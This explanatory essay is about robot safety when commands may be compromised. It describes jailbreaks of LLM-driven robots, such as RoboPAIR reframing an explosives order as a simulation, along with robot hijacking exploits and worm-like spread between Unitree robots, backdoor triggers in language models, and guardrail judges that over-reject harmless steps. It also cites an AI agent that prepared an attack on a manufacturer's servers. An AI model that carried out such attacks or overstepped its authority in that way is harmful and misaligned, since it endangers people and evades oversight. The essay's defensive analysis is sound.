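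With a directive, the car doesn't have to work out whether someone at the roadside is a firefighter, because the company can check the sender. But a car at 50 km/h covers almost 1.7 km in two minutes, so it could be well inside the area before it receives the directive. An officer standing in a junction needs the car to respond within seconds, so it still has to interpret hand signals itself. The directive channel also needs strong protection, because a forged directive could move a company's entire fleet out of a district.

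### How RoboGuard repairs a plan

Robots run by language models can follow orders in ordinary language that no designer anticipated, so nobody can list every forbidden order in advance. Researchers have therefore built checkers that examine the model's plan before the robot carries it out.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) presents a guardrail called RoboGuard. Its designers give it general rules, such as not harming people, which it applies in two stages.

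In the first stage, a trusted language model reads the rules together with a map of the robot's surroundings and the objects in them. It then writes constraints for that particular scene. It writes them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. For the hospital cart, the rule might be to keep medicine away from unauthorised people. If the map shows that the lifts are open to visitors and that Ward B has a staffed nurses' station, the constraint could be

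always (drawer open → cart at the nurses' station)

which means that whenever the drawer is open, the cart must be at the station.

In the second stage, a conventional program compares the proposed plan with the constraints. If they conflict, it looks for the plan closest to the original that satisfies every constraint. Suppose the language model's plan is to drive to the lifts, open the drawer and continue to Ward B. The repaired plan leaves out opening the drawer, so the robot refuses that step but still makes the trip.

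The paper tests RoboGuard against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to ignore its safety training. One attacker, RoboPAIR, is a program that rewrites its prompt after each failure. In one exchange, it described an order to set off explosives near people as an exercise in a simulated world. The robot's planning model produced a route, which RoboGuard rejected. RoboPAIR attributed the rejection to the target's closeness to a person, but RoboGuard rejected the next plan too.

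Across the simulated and physical experiments, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without making the robot worse at safe tasks. This may not be enough if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of working, an attacker who made 28 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A robot should therefore stop accepting orders from a sender after a few refusals and report the sender to a person.

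The quality of RoboGuard's constraints also depends on its map. If the map doesn't show a person in the corridor, the trusted model is unlikely to write a constraint that protects them.

### How PROTEA looks for harm spread over many steps

Some harmful plans consist of steps that each look safe. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table, and later serves coffee in it. A checker may miss the connection if enough ordinary chores come in between.

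PROTEA works through the plan one step at a time:

1. It removes objects that the plan doesn't use from the description of the surroundings.
2. A language model acting as judge reads the next step, the current state of the remaining objects and the steps so far, and decides whether the step is malicious.
3. If the judge approves the step, a second call to the model updates the state of the objects, for example by recording that the cup now contains bleach.
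4. If the judge rejects the step, the robot halts. In practice, it then makes a new plan with extra constraints.

A plan with 20 harmless steps takes 40 calls to the language model, while judging the whole plan at once takes one.

To test this, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 household-task plans from a simulator and inserted harmful behaviour into copies of them. They wrote 91 harmful behaviours by hand, of which 50 were direct, such as putting paper on a stove and switching it on, and 41 had delayed consequences. In the easy plans, the harmful steps were consecutive. In the medium plans, they were separated by two to four harmless steps, and in the hard plans by at least five.

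Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and precision is the share of rejected plans that were harmful. When the judge read the whole plan at once, all six models tested had a precision of at least 90%, but recall ranged from 51% for Microsoft's Phi-4 to about 96% for xAI's Grok-3-mini.

Step-by-step review substantially improved recall for the three models that had missed the most, but it made the other three worse:

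| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

With Grok-3-mini as the judge, 31% of the plans that PROTEA rejected were harmless. The judges objected, for instance, to a robot walking towards a bin, or throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous. Reviewing one step at a time apparently led them to overestimate the danger. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes, but the results suggest that a more detailed review isn't always better.

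Using several checkers can add to this problem. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026), a position paper, warns that caution accumulates if each checker applies its strictest criterion separately. Three checkers that each wrongly reject 5% of good plans could together reject up to 15%. The paper also describes a household robot that picks up something hot near a child, then freezes while still holding it because a checker rejects the plan. Refusing an order in the middle of a task can therefore cause the dangerous halt that refusal was meant to avoid. The paper recommends designing the checkers together and assigning each limit to the checker that can enforce it most precisely.

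### Whether the judge can be trusted

The main objection to letting the robot judge its orders is that an attacker can deceive or tamper with the system that judges them. *MuTRAP* (2025) shows that attackers can compromise the language models that plan robots' tasks. If the planning model also decides which orders to refuse, an attacker who controls the model also controls what the robot refuses.

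Supporters of refusal reply that a separate checker should make the decision. RoboGuard shields its trusted model from users' prompts, so an attacker can't manipulate it directly. PROTEA likewise assumes that its judge is trustworthy even if the planner isn't. A model that only reads plans and gives a written verdict may also be more careful than one controlling a robot arm. Sun and colleagues found that language models refused dangerous tasks far more often as text requests than when they had an arm to control.

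How much a separate checker helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the planner. Suppose that an attack fools the planner half the time and the checker 5% of the time. If these failures are independent, the attack gets past both in

0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%

of cases. But if the checker is another copy of the same model and reads the same prompt, it may fail nearly every time the planner does, and the attack then succeeds almost half the time. Ideally, the checker should use a different model and be as separate from the main system as an independent fallback controller. It will then cost more and probably be able to do less.

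Making a checker independent also doesn't help it identify who has authority. Both of the hospital cart's orders describe an ordinary delivery of medicine, so RoboGuard and PROTEA would probably approve either one. They are designed to catch harmful plans, and a delivery to the wrong ward isn't obviously harmful without information about which patient needs the drawer.

The cart can refuse both orders for the medicine and carry on with work that would be acceptable even if an intruder had ordered it. If it also has clean linen for Ward C, it can deliver that at its usual speed, with the medicine drawer locked and its braking check running. If the linen goes to the wrong place, the result is a nuisance rather than the injury that misdirected medicine could cause. However, the cart would still be connected to the server during the delivery, and an intruder there could keep sending orders until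 one got past the checks.

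## Cutting the robot off from its network

A security engineer would be uneasy about letting the hospital cart deliver linen while an intruder might still be sending it orders. The usual first step with a hacked office computer is to disconnect it from the network and investigate afterwards. A robot can disconnect itself, which is called self-isolation. Halting stops the robot's movement but leaves the intruder connected to a machine with a working computer, several radios and often a camera.

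### What an intruder can do with a halted robot

A halt ordered by the main software lasts only until that software cancels it, so an intruder may be able to set the robot moving again unless someone has pressed the emergency button. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes how Qu Shipei, a researcher at the security company DARKNAVY, took over a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller, so an owner could not have used the controller to stop it. On Qu's command, the robot then rushed towards a reporter, swinging its fist.

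A halted robot can also be used to spy on people. Qu claims in *Skynet Starter Kit*, the abstract of a conference talk, that DARKNAVY found a way to take complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet, including its live camera and speaker. Some robots send out sensitive data even without an intruder. Mayoral-Vilches found in the 2025 study that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent audio, images, positions and motor data to outside servers without asking for consent.

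The security company Recorded Future (2026) warns that a compromised robot can also give an attacker lasting remote access to an organisation's internal network. Even a cart parked against a wall could therefore help someone attack the hospital's patient records.

### How a hijacked robot can infect others

In September 2025, security researchers published UniPwn, a way for anyone within Bluetooth range to take complete control of several four-legged and humanoid Unitree models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) quotes their warning that an infected robot could search for others nearby and take them over automatically. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the security group AHA!'s advisory on one of the flaws, adds that an attacker could walk a hijacked robot towards other vulnerable robots and infect them as they came into range.

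Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the flaw described in its advisory.

There is less evidence of robots actually infecting each other. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, a hijacked robot used short-range radio to infect another that was not connected to any network. The account is second-hand, and neither Qu's abstract nor Qiao's article mentions a second robot.

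A later case is better documented. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, describes how the researcher Olivier Laflamme combined two new flaws to take over a G1 and showed how it could attack others nearby. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an article in a Russian computer security magazine, reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots but tested the spread from robot to robot on only two, in the same room. Unitree closed one attack route, through its cloud service, in July 2026. It had also prepared patches for most of the other problems, but Хакер could not establish whether owners had received them. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) also describes the fixed versions as unverified.

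Two robots in a room are a long way from a working fleet, but a simple calculation shows what would decide whether an infection spread. Suppose that a hijacked robot comes within range of c others per hour, infects each with probability p, and stays active for T hours before something isolates it. While most of the fleet is still uninfected, it infects on average

R = c × p × T

others. If R is below 1, the infection dies out. With 12 encounters an hour and an even chance of infection at each, R = 6T, so the fleet has to isolate each hijacked robot within ten minutes.

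Missed infections can matter more than slow responses. If a detector isolates 90% of hijacked robots within eight seconds but misses the other 10%, which then circulate for an eight-hour shift, R is about 4.8, nearly all of it from the missed robots. A fleet therefore also needs protection that works when an infected robot doesn't isolate itself.

### Isolation by degrees

A robot can cut off some of its network contact and keep the rest. The mildest step is to ignore one command source. If the hospital cart detects that the fleet server may be compromised, it can reject the server's commands and still accept the pharmacist's. This causes little disruption, but it helps only if the cart has identified the right source, and it doesn't prevent an intruder with access to the cart's software from sending data out.

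A stricter step is for the robot to accept only signed stop orders. The sender signs an order by using a secret key to compute a code from the message. The robot checks the code with a matching public key, which can't create signatures, so an intruder who copies that key from the robot still can't forge an order. Each order must also carry a higher number than the last, so that the robot rejects an old order that someone has recorded and sent again.

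Someone who steals the secret key can stop the robot but can't send it anywhere. The key should still be kept off the fleet server, where an intruder could use it. The robot also has to keep a receiver on, and a flaw in the program that reads incoming messages could let an attacker in before any signature is checked.

The robot can remove that risk by sending its status and receiving nothing. People then know where it is and whether its battery is running low, but they can't stop it remotely or answer its questions. Ordinary Wi-Fi needs traffic in both directions to maintain a connection, so a truly one-way link requires a separate transmitter with no receiver. An intruder could still use the link to send data out, unless separate hardware restricts it to a few fixed status messages.

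Switching off every radio, including Bluetooth and any mobile data connection, closes every wireless route. A robot that turned off only its Wi-Fi would still have been open to UniPwn. The switch should cut power to the radios from outside the main computer, since an intruder who controls that computer could turn them back on in software.

| What the robot does | Remote stop | Location and status | Answers from a person | Network updates |
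|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores one source | Yes, from other sources | Yes | Yes, from other sources | Yes, from other sources |
| Accepts only signed stop orders | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sends status, receives nothing | No | Yes | No | No |
| Switches off all radios | No | No | No | No |

A robot cut off from its network can't receive an update that might remove the flaw. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech university institute CIIRC, describes status reporting and wireless updates as a standard part of the cloud services around humanoids. If the neural network that controls the robot runs in a data centre, cutting the link also leaves the robot with only its fallback controller.

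The rest of the fleet can also isolate a robot by rejecting its messages. This works even if the intruder has disabled the suspect robot's own defences, and it can be combined with any row of the table. Other carts would ignore its claim that a lift is free, for example, and refuse any order or software it passed on. They would also lose its genuine warnings and position reports, so they would need their own sensors to avoid it. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article paid for by the security vendor VicOne, argues for containing the affected part in this way without stopping the whole fleet unnecessarily.

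Robots can reject another robot's messages only if they can tell which robot sent them. If a fleet shares one key, a hijacked robot can pose as any other. Sabouri contrasts Boston Dynamics' Spot, which has separate keys for each robot, with Unitree's machines, which have had weaknesses in credentials shared across a fleet. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports related flaws in Shark robot vacuums that could have let them command one another.

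For the hospital cart, accepting only signed stop orders seems a sensible start. It protects against both the server and the tablet without the cart having to decide which one is hostile. But the pharmacist can no longer send the cart to a ward, so someone may have to fetch the medicine. To let the pharmacist still direct it, the hospital could have the cart accept one other kind of signed message, a choice between destinations the cart has already offered, from a device that doesn't depend on the fleet server.

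### The order of steps

Disconnecting immediately could leave a drone in the air or a walking robot halfway up a staircase, with nobody able to help. The robot should prepare first, but every second of preparation gives the intruder more time. It can reduce this risk by rejecting all orders except signed stops from the outset, then working through four steps:

1. Reach a stable posture, or a place where it can safely stay.
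2. Save its logs to storage that the main computer can add to but can't erase. They may be the only record of what the intruder did, and an intruder with full control would probably try to delete them.
3. Send a last signed message with its location, its condition, the reason for isolating itself and what it will do next.
4. Disconnect.

Suppose the cart takes four seconds to roll to the wall, one to save the recent part of its log and one to send the message. It might then wait two seconds for an acknowledgement, for a total of eight seconds before it disconnects. It should disconnect even if no acknowledgement arrives, because otherwise an intruder could keep the link open by blocking the reply.

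The signing key for the last message should be stored on the safety controller or other separate hardware. If it were on the main computer, an intruder could send a genuine-looking message that everything was fine. That hardware also needs its own way to check the cart's position and speed, or it might sign false information from the main computer.

Some situations call for a different order. If a hijacked robot is already infecting others, the rest of the fleet should reject its messages immediately, which doesn't affect the hijacked robot's balance. If someone is using a robot's camera to spy on a patient, the robot can turn the camera off while still walking to a safe place, provided it doesn't need that camera to navigate. The robot should leave the links it needs for its own safety open until last.

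### When a missing heartbeat triggers another response

Once the robot disconnects, it and the server stop receiving each other's heartbeats. Programs on both sides may treat this as an ordinary lost connection, and their responses can undo the isolation or make it dangerous.

Suppose the cart has parked by the wall and switched off its radios. Another program on the cart checks for a heartbeat signal from the server every second. After five missed signals, it treats the Wi-Fi as failed and drives the cart back to its charging station with the medicine still on board. A drone that cuts its own connection might similarly fly to its stored home point, which would take it to the intruder if the intruder had changed that point.

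The server might also record the delivery as failed and send a second cart with the same medicine. If a nurse then collected the first cart's drawer by hand, the ward would have two doses for one patient. In a convoy or a warehouse, other robots that depend on the isolated robot's signal might all stop.

Designers can avoid much of this by treating isolation as a separate mode, in which a single program controls what happens next and the usual lost-link procedure is disabled. In its last signed message, the robot tells the server that it will stop transmitting and to hold the delivery until a person has located the drawer. If that message doesn't get through, the server can't distinguish isolation from a breakdown, so its response to unexplained silence must be safe in either case. It should ask a person to check before sending more medicine.

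Someone should also check in person on a robot that reports itself isolated. An intruder could send a false report so that the hospital thinks the cart is parked by the lifts while it is driving around elsewhere.

### Robotic intrusion prevention systems

A person or program must decide when to isolate the robot. Ordinary network security tools can block suspicious traffic, but they can't interpret a robot's internal messages. *Towards a Robotic Intrusion Prevention System* (Martín, Soriano-Salvador and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed for robots that use ROS 2, a common framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages over named channels.

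Their system checks these messages against rules, each with a name, a condition and a set of actions to take when the condition is true. The system has ranked alert levels, and a detected threat can switch the robot into a mode with reduced functions. For example, a rule might make the robot slow down and stop recording video if an unfamiliar program starts sending motor commands. Designers can define these modes separately from the robot's normal tasks, so they don't have to rewrite every task to account for intruders.

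Martín and colleagues tested the approach on a real social robot under several kinds of attack. They reported, as first results, that it protected people's safety and privacy. The system runs within the same ROS 2 framework as the robot's other programs, so an intruder with full control of the robot's computer could probably turn it off. An older tool, ROS-defender, went further by cutting compromised programs off from the rest of the robot, but it worked only with the previous version of ROS.

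A more recent system reports much faster and stronger protection. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, a paper mainly about European cybersecurity law, describes trials of the Robot Immune System on a Unitree G1 and a robotic lawn mower made by Hookii. It combines a firewall and secure logging with an AI agent that watches for intrusions and responds to them. A second AI agent attacked each robot, first without this protection and then with it:

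| | Unitree G1 | Hookii mower |
|---|---|---|
| Attack objectives achieved without protection | 79% | 75% |
| Attack objectives achieved with protection | 14% | 8% |
| Time to flag the intrusion | under 8 s | under 12 s |

With the protection on, no attack gained full control of the G1 or overrode the mower's safety functions. On the G1, the defender replaced the encryption keys and blocked the intrusion. On the mower, it closed an unprotected service, isolated the channel that carried commands from the network and restored the boundary the mower must stay within.

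These results are encouraging if they hold up, since eight seconds is much less than the roughly one minute that DARKNAVY's takeover lasted. But Mayoral-Vilches has a commercial interest in the outcome, having founded Alias Robotics, the company behind both the defender and the line of attacking agents. The paper calls the defender's actions and timings "illustrative". It also describes the protected robots as staying in operation, but its results table lists the mower as safely halted. An independent team should repeat the trials with attackers that the company didn't build, and should count false alarms as well as missed attacks.

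A cart at 1.5 m/s travels 12 m in eight seconds, so even a fast intrusion detector can't replace the braking check that stops the cart for people.

### How much a robot may do in its own defence

Closing a link takes a fraction of a second, but a security team may need hours to work out what has happened. *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026), a paper about ships and aircraft from the Dutch research organisation TNO, compares these fast and slow responses to two kinds of human thinking. A fast loop on each component reacts automatically according to rules, and a slow loop in a central security office analyses evidence from the whole system. The owner sets the limits at which the fast loop acts, based on how much risk they will accept.

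They recommend isolating parts of a system with as little disruption to its work as possible. Their six design principles include "proportional response" and "as autonomous as possible", and they want operators to oversee and control the automatic response. These aims can conflict, because waiting for an operator's approval slows the response.

A designer could resolve this by letting robots that already work more independently do more to defend themselves. A robot with a human driver would warn the driver and let them choose what to do. It would close a link on its own only if it had lost contact with the driver or had strong evidence that someone was impersonating them. A hospital cart that works alone for hours could restrict its own communications whenever it was parked, then tell a person. Any robot, however independent, should get approval before doing anything that affects others,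 such as changing the keys for a whole fleet.

A robot should not be allowed to attack a suspected intruder's computer, because it can easily be wrong about where an attack came from. The computer that seems to be sending hostile orders to the hospital cart may be a nurse's stolen tablet or a server that other patients depend on. Such a counterattack is technically possible. In the 2025 study, Mayoral-Vilches used an AI agent on a G1 to map the manufacturer's servers and prepare an attack on them.

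### An intruder who is already inside

Disconnecting a robot stops new instructions from arriving, but it doesn't remove software that an intruder has already installed. That software can keep running, and losing the network may even trigger it. Hidden behaviour in a language model, such as dropping its safety training when it receives a certain phrase, also works without a connection. The fallback controller should therefore keep control of an isolated robot.

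Finner and colleagues propose regularly restarting software in a state that its maker has certified as secure, which clears malicious code that exists only in memory. Restarting won't help if an intruder has altered what runs at startup. Andreas Makris, one of the researchers who found UniPwn, told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could do this on a Unitree robot and also block new firmware without the owner noticing. A technician would then have to reinstall the software by a route the compromised system doesn't control.

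Owners can reduce the danger in advance. In the same article, Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to disable Bluetooth. This limits who can reach the robot but lets the owner stay in contact with it. He also said owners need to hack the robot themselves to secure it properly, which is too much to expect of most hospitals.

The greatest risk of isolation is losing the ability to stop a machine that is still moving. If the drone flying at 10 m/s with 300 s of battery left switched off its radios and kept flying, nobody could call it back, and it could come down anywhere within 3 km in still air. A fast or heavy machine should therefore keep a separate receiver for signed stop or landing orders until it has come to rest, unless that receiver is under attack.

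### What an isolated robot may still do

A robot in safe standby must still monitor its battery and temperature and respond to its physical emergency button. It can use a light or a recorded message to tell passers-by why it has stopped. If it is blocking a hospital bed, it could let staff release its brakes and push it aside while keeping the medicine drawer locked.

It is harder to say whether a robot that has isolated itself should finish work it had already accepted. A cart taking clean linen to Ward C should complete the trip only if the trip would be harmless even if the order were forged, and if the cart's fallback controller can drive it there. Even an order that a trusted person seems to have given well before the first sign of trouble could be forged, because the intrusion may have begun earlier. An intruder could have spent a week in the server before leaving an unexplained login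 in the log, in which case last week's orders are no more reliable than today's.

US military policy contains a stricter form of this idea. The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers to ensure that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost contact with its operators, it would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The department reissued the directive in 2023, so designers using the rule as a model should check the current wording.

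Under a civilian equivalent, an isolated robot could finish a specific action that a person has approved but could not choose a new one. The hospital cart, for example, could not pick a ward for itself, however confident it was. But the military rule was written for lost communications and assumes that the earlier selection was genuine. After a suspected compromise, the robot also needs evidence of who approved the action, such as a signature made with a key that the intruder couldn't have reached. Without that evidence, the cart should stay by the wall with the drawer locked, and someone should come for the medicine.

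## When the halt itself causes harm

When the hospital cart has no better option, it stops by a wall with its drawer locked. This endangers hardly anyone, at least until somebody needs the medicine. A machine-safety engineer who recommends halting at the first sign of trouble assumes that most robots can stop as safely. Robotaxis offer the best public evidence on whether that is true, because many have stopped on busy streets.

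### A hundred robotaxis stop in Wuhan

Around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan, China, started reporting driverless taxis that had stopped in the middle of the road and wouldn't move. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu.

The police confirmed few details. According to Reuters, they blamed a "system failure" and said that the passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt. A traffic officer said in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet that the failure had affected at least 100 cars. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* gives a preliminary police figure of more than 100.

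The passengers were still in some danger. Several cars had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, an elevated road without traffic lights, while other vehicles passed on both sides. The doors opened, but some people were too frightened to get out. One passenger's car had stopped after a corner, and its screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually left the car without help. Local media reported that others had waited for nearly two hours.

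According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet ifeng a hundred days after the outage, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers. This triggered their "minimal risk strategy", which made them stop where they were, and several drivers ran into the back of them. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), an article in a South Korean newspaper, also mentions rear-end collisions, as well as emergency call buttons that didn't work properly. Collisions without injuries would be consistent with the police statement.

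The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. A customer service agent told one stranded passenger that there was a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), but the screen in the same car had displayed a message attributing the stop to the driving system. Baidu had not published a cause by early September. It is also unclear why only part of the fleet stopped. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, although the Los Angeles Times puts it in the hundreds. Many of the others may have been parked, or using servers that still worked.

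If lost contact was the cause, the cars did what Baidu had designed them to do. If their cameras, brakes and steering were working normally, as they may have been, the cars had most of what they needed to reach a road shoulder or the next exit. Instead they stopped in a live lane, which is a poor response to a failed network, though it would be reasonable if the cameras had failed.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. In April the authorities told local governments to carry out self-inspections and supervise road tests more strictly. Bloomberg reported that China had also stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, which would keep companies from enlarging their fleets or starting in new cities, but Reuters said in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* that it could not verify this. Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's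 suburbs in August. According to FintecDaily, its updated terms of service list network failures, lost communications and hacking among the known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride. These terms may help Baidu in court, but they don't reduce the danger of stopping on a ring road.

### What China now requires when the network fails

China was already writing a mandatory safety standard for automated driving when the Wuhan cars stopped. A February draft required a Level 3 car, which drives itself but can ask a human driver to take over, to act if the driver doesn't respond. According to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026), the car could then move out of the way of traffic and stop.

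The industry ministry published a later draft on 17 June and gave the public a week to comment, according to Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026). According to ifeng, a clause directly relevant to Wuhan says that if communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the driving system has to carry out a reasonable control strategy using only what is on board and may not leave the problem to remote staff.

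China approved the standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) reproduces the ministry's summary. The standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking. A system must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive human, and the standard sets out when it must start its minimal risk strategy and how to carry it out. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* lists one of Baidu's Apollo companies among the drafters.

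The technology news site TechNode reports that the final text is public and covers remote assistance. Manufacturers will need to check its exact wording on lost communications, because the June clause, as ifeng describes it, is ambiguous. "Reasonable" could mean driving to the shoulder, but a company might claim that a gentle stop in the lane with hazard lights on is reasonable too. The clause would clearly rule out a car that stops and waits for instructions that can't reach it.

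According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require the operator to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. The guide was compiled with the help of language models and includes a warning to check the official texts.

### The Cruise car that moved after it had stopped

The Wuhan case suggests that a car should get out of traffic before it stops for long, but moving can also be dangerous. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco tried to get out of traffic while a woman was trapped underneath it.

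The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A human driver in the next lane had hit the woman and thrown her into its path. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed what followed from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Time after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hit the woman at about 30 km/h, and its software recorded a side impact |
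| 0.23 s | A front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 s | The car came to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It started moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connected to its video and audio while it was still moving |
| 5.8 s | It detected wheel slip, caused by her legs, and began to slow down |
| 8.8 s | It came to rest |

In those last seven seconds, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries.

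The software's response depended on how it classified the collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car would stay where it was after some collisions, but in many cases would pull over out of traffic. The software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over. Pulling over would have achieved nothing even if nobody had been under the car. According to Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024), the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the driving software failed to detect this because of an error in the car's estimated position.

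A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never classified them as part of a person. A much cruder check stopped the car because her body was resisting its movement and a wheel had begun to spin. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless cars. The corrected version would have kept the car still. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a fleet driving a million miles a month could expect one every 10 to 100 months. California had suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, after a dispute over whether the company had told regulators about the dragging. The chief executive later resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce.

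Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for its remote assistants before moving. They connected about three seconds after it first stopped, and they had seen the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps. If the car had waited ten seconds, people who knew it had hit someone would have been watching before it moved.

The risk from a wait like this is probably small on a city street. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of running into a stationary car. In a 30-second wait about eight vehicles arrive, and the chance that one of them hits the car is less than 1 in 1,000. If being hit from behind and dragging a trapped person were equally harmful, waiting would be better whenever the chance that somebody was under the car was higher than the chance of being hit. After a collision with something the car can't identify, the chance that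 somebody is underneath is surely much higher.

Koopman also suggests that Cruise might have designed the car to move so quickly because its robotaxis had already drawn intense public criticism for blocking traffic and getting in the way of emergency crews. Criticism of halts can therefore make a fleet more dangerous if the company responds by making its cars move before they have enough information.

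The halt also harmed the woman, since the car came to rest with a tyre on her leg. But when emergency crews arrived, they asked for the car to stay in place while they freed her. This suggests a stricter rule after a collision than after a lost connection. A car that has only lost its network can use its own sensors to leave the lane, but one that has hit something should stay where it is until a person, or a sensor with a view underneath, has established that nobody is under it. The European rules don't make this distinction. They include an accident among the reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and require the car to stop in the safest possible place, which after a collision is usually where it already is.

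### When standby runs out of power

Some harmful halts begin without a fault or a warning. On the evening of 4 July 2026, nearly 100,000 people came to watch fireworks near San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge, and Waymo's robotaxis got stuck in the traffic jam afterwards. Unlike the Wuhan cars, they were working properly and waiting for a gap, but their computers and sensors kept drawing power and some of the batteries ran out.

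Reports differ on how many cars were affected. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens of stranded cars, some of which had lost power and needed towing, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* says the problem affected around a dozen. Both report no injuries. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) says Waymo's staff and the local authorities, particularly the fire department, took several hours to get through the jam and move the cars. The fire department had more urgent work that night because two other Waymos caught fire after driving over fireworks.

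An electric car has a deadline for waiting that works like the drone's:

waiting time = (energy left − energy needed to get clear) / power used while waiting

Suppose a car has 9 kWh left, reserves 2 kWh to reach a side street, and uses 3 kW for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. It can wait for two hours and twenty minutes. If the passengers have left and it can cut its consumption to 1 kW, it can wait for seven hours. If it uses up its reserve, it can't move out of the way when the jam clears, and it causes another jam.

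The deadline doesn't help much if the car has nowhere to go by then. A car inside the jam is stuck even with 2 kWh in reserve. Waymo therefore has to deal with the problem earlier, for instance by not sending a car with a low battery into a crowd of 100,000 people. Lautier reports in *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco* that the company had reduced its service near the waterfront and had a representative in the city's emergency centre, but these measures evidently weren't enough.

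San Francisco can't set most of the rules for robotaxis, because the state issues the permits. Its mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California's transportation secretary for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The standards he wants would require companies to clear a stuck car from a traffic lane immediately, change routes and service areas as events unfold, share data on immobilised cars with the city, and prove that they can cope with large crowds. A car with a flat battery can't move itself out of the lane, so somebody nearby would need a quick way to release its brakes and push it.

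### Ambulances behind a stopped car

A halted car can harm people who are nowhere near it, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance that is stuck behind it. The American legal news site Legal Reader describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026. Police officers trained for this situation moved the car without much delay. In an earlier case, a Cruise car held up an ambulance carrying a man hit by a bus. He later died, but investigators found that the robotaxi wasn't at fault. Some of the Waymos that stopped during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 also got in the way of emergency vehicles.

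These cases show that halted robotaxis have delayed ambulances, but not that a delay has killed anyone. The accounts omit how many minutes each ambulance lost and how long a human driver would have taken to clear the way. A fair comparison would need both, since human drivers also block ambulances. But a human driver can usually see the lights and pull onto the pavement, while a robotaxi that has halted because its software might be compromised may not move for anyone.

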